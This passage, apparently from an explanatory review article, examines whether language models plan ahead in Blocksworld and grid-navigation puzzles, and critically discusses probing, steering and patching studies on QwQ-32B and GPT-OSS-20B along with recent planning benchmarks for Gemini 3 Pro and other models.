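A model that writes out its reasoning first clearly looks ahead in one sense, because it works out later moves in readable text before it writes the first move of its answer. Researchers could test whether the model uses this reasoning by editing it, for instance to say that the red block can stay where it is, and checking whether the plan changes. Probes are still useful for finding out whether the activations represent moves before the model writes them in its reasoning.

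### When to take the measurement

| Where the probe takes the hidden state | Moves already in the text | What a high score for a later move could mean |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any reasoning | none | the model has information about the plan without having written any working |
| During the reasoning, before it mentions the move | some others | the activations are ahead of the text |
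| During the reasoning, after it mentions the move | the move itself, perhaps among rejected ones | possibly a copy |
| Just before the final plan | usually the whole plan | possibly a copy |

Measurements can still test lookahead only if they are taken before the text mentions the move, and they need the same puzzle-based baselines as before. During the reasoning, the baseline must also include the text so far. If the model has just written "blue must be clear", the text alone is enough to predict that something is about to go on blue.

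Random sampling limits what a probe can predict at the end of the prompt. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different plans. The hidden states at the end of the prompt are identical in all those runs, and the probe therefore makes the same prediction every time. Its accuracy can't exceed the average, over prompts x, of

max_a P(a | x),

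where P(a | x) is how often the model ends up giving answer a. If it starts with red in 60% of runs and with green in 40%, no probe can predict the first move correctly more than 60% of the time. In puzzles with two equally good plans, this limit would show how far the prompt alone settles the model's choice and how far the choice depends on what it happens to write.

### Learning what "attack" means

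Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names of actions and predicates with unrelated words. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". "Block C is on block A" becomes "block C craves block A". The prompt lists the preconditions and effects of each action, so a model can still work out what the words mean.

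*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, from February 2026, studied how QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, does this. On 300 puzzles with four blocks, QwQ solved 96% in ordinary wording and 35% with the names above (33% in another part of the paper). Its reasoning averaged about 3,600 tokens on the ordinary puzzles and 16,200 on the renamed ones. Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for QwQ, solved 21% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones.

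Accuracy varied widely with the choice of words, from 5% to 48% across the other sets of real words. Gardening terms (plant, harvest, nurture, prune) were among the hardest, perhaps because they form a coherent story that the model has to ignore. Random strings of letters were the easiest, at 65%, because QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back. The researchers left that version out of their analysis of activations.

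To follow an action's representation, they collected the hidden states wherever its name occurred in a short stretch of the reasoning, and averaged them over many puzzles. Call the result r_a for action a. They then centred it by subtracting the average for all four actions:

r̃_a = r_a − (r_pick-up + r_put-down + r_stack + r_unstack) / 4.

Centring the four vectors removes what they share and leaves what distinguishes each action from the others. Averaging each action's centred vectors over all the namings gives a "cross-naming" vector, which should keep the action's meaning but not the particular word used for it.

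As the reasoning went on, the vectors for the same action in different namings became more alike. The similarity levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, typically when QwQ stopped examining single actions and began joining them into sequences. The vectors for different actions moved apart, which the paper interprets as the model actively distinguishing them. But centring accounts for at least part of this separation, because it makes the four cross-naming vectors add up to zero. When a vector becomes more similar to the matching one, its average similarity to the other three must therefore fall.

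When the researchers ran the base model on the text QwQ had written, it showed much the same convergence, slightly more slowly. Processing a long discussion of the puzzle is apparently enough to produce this convergence. The researchers conclude that a reasoning model differs mainly because it writes enough text for the adaptation to happen and be useful.

None of this concerns future moves. Each vector averages over mentions of an action in many puzzles, with different blocks and at different points in the reasoning, so anything specific to one plan, such as moving green onto blue after red has moved, largely cancels out.

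### Do better action vectors help?

The same study tested whether QwQ uses these representations. In the main experiment, the researchers took vectors from 7,000 tokens into the reasoning and inserted them much earlier, wherever an action or predicate was mentioned between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At each mention they replaced the hidden state h with

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

and rescaled the result to the original length. The vector v came either from the same naming or from the average across namings. As a control they used random vectors of the same size. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 14 namings with about 100 puzzles each.

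| Layer | Vectors from the same naming | Cross-naming vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 | +1.79 | −0.36 |
| 30 | +0.64 | +1.36 | not listed |
| 40 | +0.57 | +1.43 | not listed |
| 50 | +0.36 | +0.93 | not listed |

In the first ten layers, random vectors also improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that any disturbance there weakens the misleading everyday meaning of the word. A gain in those layers is therefore not evidence that the inserted vector carried a better meaning.

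From layer 20 the refined vectors did better than random ones, but the largest average gain was less than two puzzles in a hundred. The paper's headline improvement, from 33% to 43%, comes from the most responsive naming at its best layer. Three of the eight gains from refined vectors are statistically significant when tested individually, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests, because the smallest p-value is 0.021.

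As another control, the researchers ran a smaller exploratory test in which they shuffled the vectors so that each action received another action's vector. This reduced accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry the meanings of individual actions. From layer 30 on, however, the shuffled assignment improved accuracy about as much as the correct one, so the gains in late layers may not depend on those meanings.

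In the patching test, the researchers fully replaced the hidden states at action and predicate names between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. Matching cross-naming vectors gave higher accuracy than shuffled ones. But QwQ also kept reasonable accuracy when a single vector replaced the hidden states for all four actions, which suggests it can recover much of the necessary information from the surrounding text.

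Negative steering gives somewhat firmer evidence. The researchers subtracted each action's refined vector from the activations and compared the result with subtracting shuffled vectors. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower with the correct vectors than with the shuffled ones (standard error 1.06) when they intervened from layer 10 to layer 30, and 2.3 points lower when they stopped at layer 20. The comparison with shuffled vectors is needed because almost any large change to the activations can harm a long piece of reasoning. QwQ seems to make some use of its adapted action meanings, though the measured effect is small.

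### Upcoming moves before and after reasoning

The grid-navigation study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probes for future moves in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At every step the model receives the whole grid, reasons briefly and answers with one move up, down, left or right. The probe takes hidden states from three tokens, either just before or just after the reasoning. The researchers trained it on 3,000 routes the model had taken and tested it on 300 others.

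| Moves the probe must all get right | Probe | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | one layer | 45.5% | 50.6% | 25% |
| Next move | two layers | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves | two layers | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

Chance accuracy for N moves is 0.25^N, from guessing evenly among the four directions. Four-layer probes were not consistently better than two-layer ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the probe isn't solving the grid itself.

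Reasoning made the next move much easier to decode, but sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before the model reasoned. The accuracy of a separate probe for the grid's layout also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The researchers suggest that the model shifts from representing the layout and a rough route to representing its next move.

The probe clearly misses some of the information in the model. By the end of its reasoning, the model has almost always settled on a move. The researchers found that the chosen action had a probability close to 1 at that stage, but their best probe identified it only two times out of three. A low probe score for a longer sequence of moves is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a longer plan.

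The scores above chance are hard to interpret too. If the goal lies up and to the right in an open grid, every shortest route uses only two of the four directions. Guessing between those two at random would get all five moves right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and guessing that the route continues straight could do better. The study's probes show that the activations contain the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. Some or all of the 7.3% could come from those positions, even if the model hasn't computed a route.

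The model gives one move per call, so it does not need to plan the later moves when it chooses the first. It chooses each later move in a new call, after reasoning again about the updated grid. It may well follow the route the probe predicted just because it behaves consistently across calls. The routes averaged 4.93 moves, so many ended before the fifth, and it is unclear from the description how the scoring treats these shorter routes.

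The researchers also patched activations between pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the correct move. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, including attempts at the positions that the probes read. Patching all layers at once did change it, both at the grid description and just before the answer. Single-layer patches after the reasoning may have failed because, if the text already names the move, later layers can get it from there instead of from the edited layer.

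### What carries over to Blocksworld

The design transfers to Blocksworld better than the numerical results do. A Blocksworld study could probe hidden states just before and just after the reasoning, and report how often the probe predicts all of the first N moves correctly. It could also use the model's actual moves as labels, which would work even for the puzzles with tied plans that Men and colleagues excluded.

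The grid scores themselves don't transfer to Blocksworld, because finding the right order of moves is often most of the problem there. In a grid, moving towards the goal often works, especially when there are few walls, and the agent can usually take its steps right and up in either order. Preparing later moves is also more useful to a model that answers with a complete plan than to one that will see a new grid before each step.

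QwQ-32B would be a good candidate for such a study, since its weights are public and it solves nearly all ordinary four-block puzzles. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published one.

### How well do current models solve Blocksworld?

The strongest models now solve puzzles much larger than any used for probing. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, which appears to be the newest detailed Blocksworld result for a leading model. They gave the model the formal rules, one solved example and the initial state as a shuffled list of statements. In one series, it had to dig blocks out of many different towers and build them into one. It produced valid plans for instances with more than 100 such blocks, while LAMA, a widely used general planning program, reached its limit at about 25. Gemini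 solved about 58% of the series, which went up to 220 blocks.

These puzzles are big, but most of them need little lookahead. Each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions, so everything above that block can go to the table and stay there, and no block has to move twice. A greedy rule that uncovers the required blocks and then stacks them from the bottom up finds an optimal plan.

When Bohnet and colleagues put two required blocks in each tower, Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58%, but its plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It found an optimal plan for only 10% of the instances, compared with 21% in the simpler series. The 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that successful plans in the simpler series are always optimal, since it means that only slightly more than a third of them were.

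Gemini's written reasoning grew steadily, at about 47 tokens for each action in the optimal plan. The smallest puzzle in another series requires moving ten blocks out of the way and then stacking one block on another, which takes 22 actions, or roughly 1,000 tokens at this rate. In the published summary of its reasoning, Gemini lists the seven blocks above one target and the three above the other, then drafts the actions in order before answering. A probe at the start of the answer would almost certainly detect the later moves, because Gemini has already drafted them.

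Bohnet and colleagues regard the steady growth as evidence that the model simulates the plan step by step. The growth would fit equally well if the model wrote the plan out a few times and checked it. A search through alternative plans would normally grow much faster than the plan's length, so the result gives little reason to think that Gemini is searching. Bohnet and colleagues note that testing whether Gemini's internal representations also help would require access to its activations, which Google doesn't offer.

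Weaker models do less well. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 50 tasks from five planning domains, including Blocksworld. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan at once. When the models acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the attempt, none exceeded 40%. These figures pool all five domains, and at least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is small and old.

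Asking for written reasoning raised success by up to 20 points in three of the four models, but no gain remained significant after Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Success drops in step-by-step mode even though the tasks are no harder, since an agent could always work out the full plan first and then carry it out. Models that act one move at a time, as GPT-OSS-20B did in the grids, may therefore not be using all their planning ability.

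Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without special training in reasoning, on the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles while replacing a growing share of the names with meaningless tokens. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few puzzles, but any real difference must come from the names because nothing else in the puzzles changed.

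Their setup is also closer than Gemini's to the conditions where probing is most informative. They told the model to output only the plan and counted any line that wasn't an action as a failure. Its successful answers therefore contained no written reasoning, so any reasoning beyond the actions themselves had to happen in the activations.
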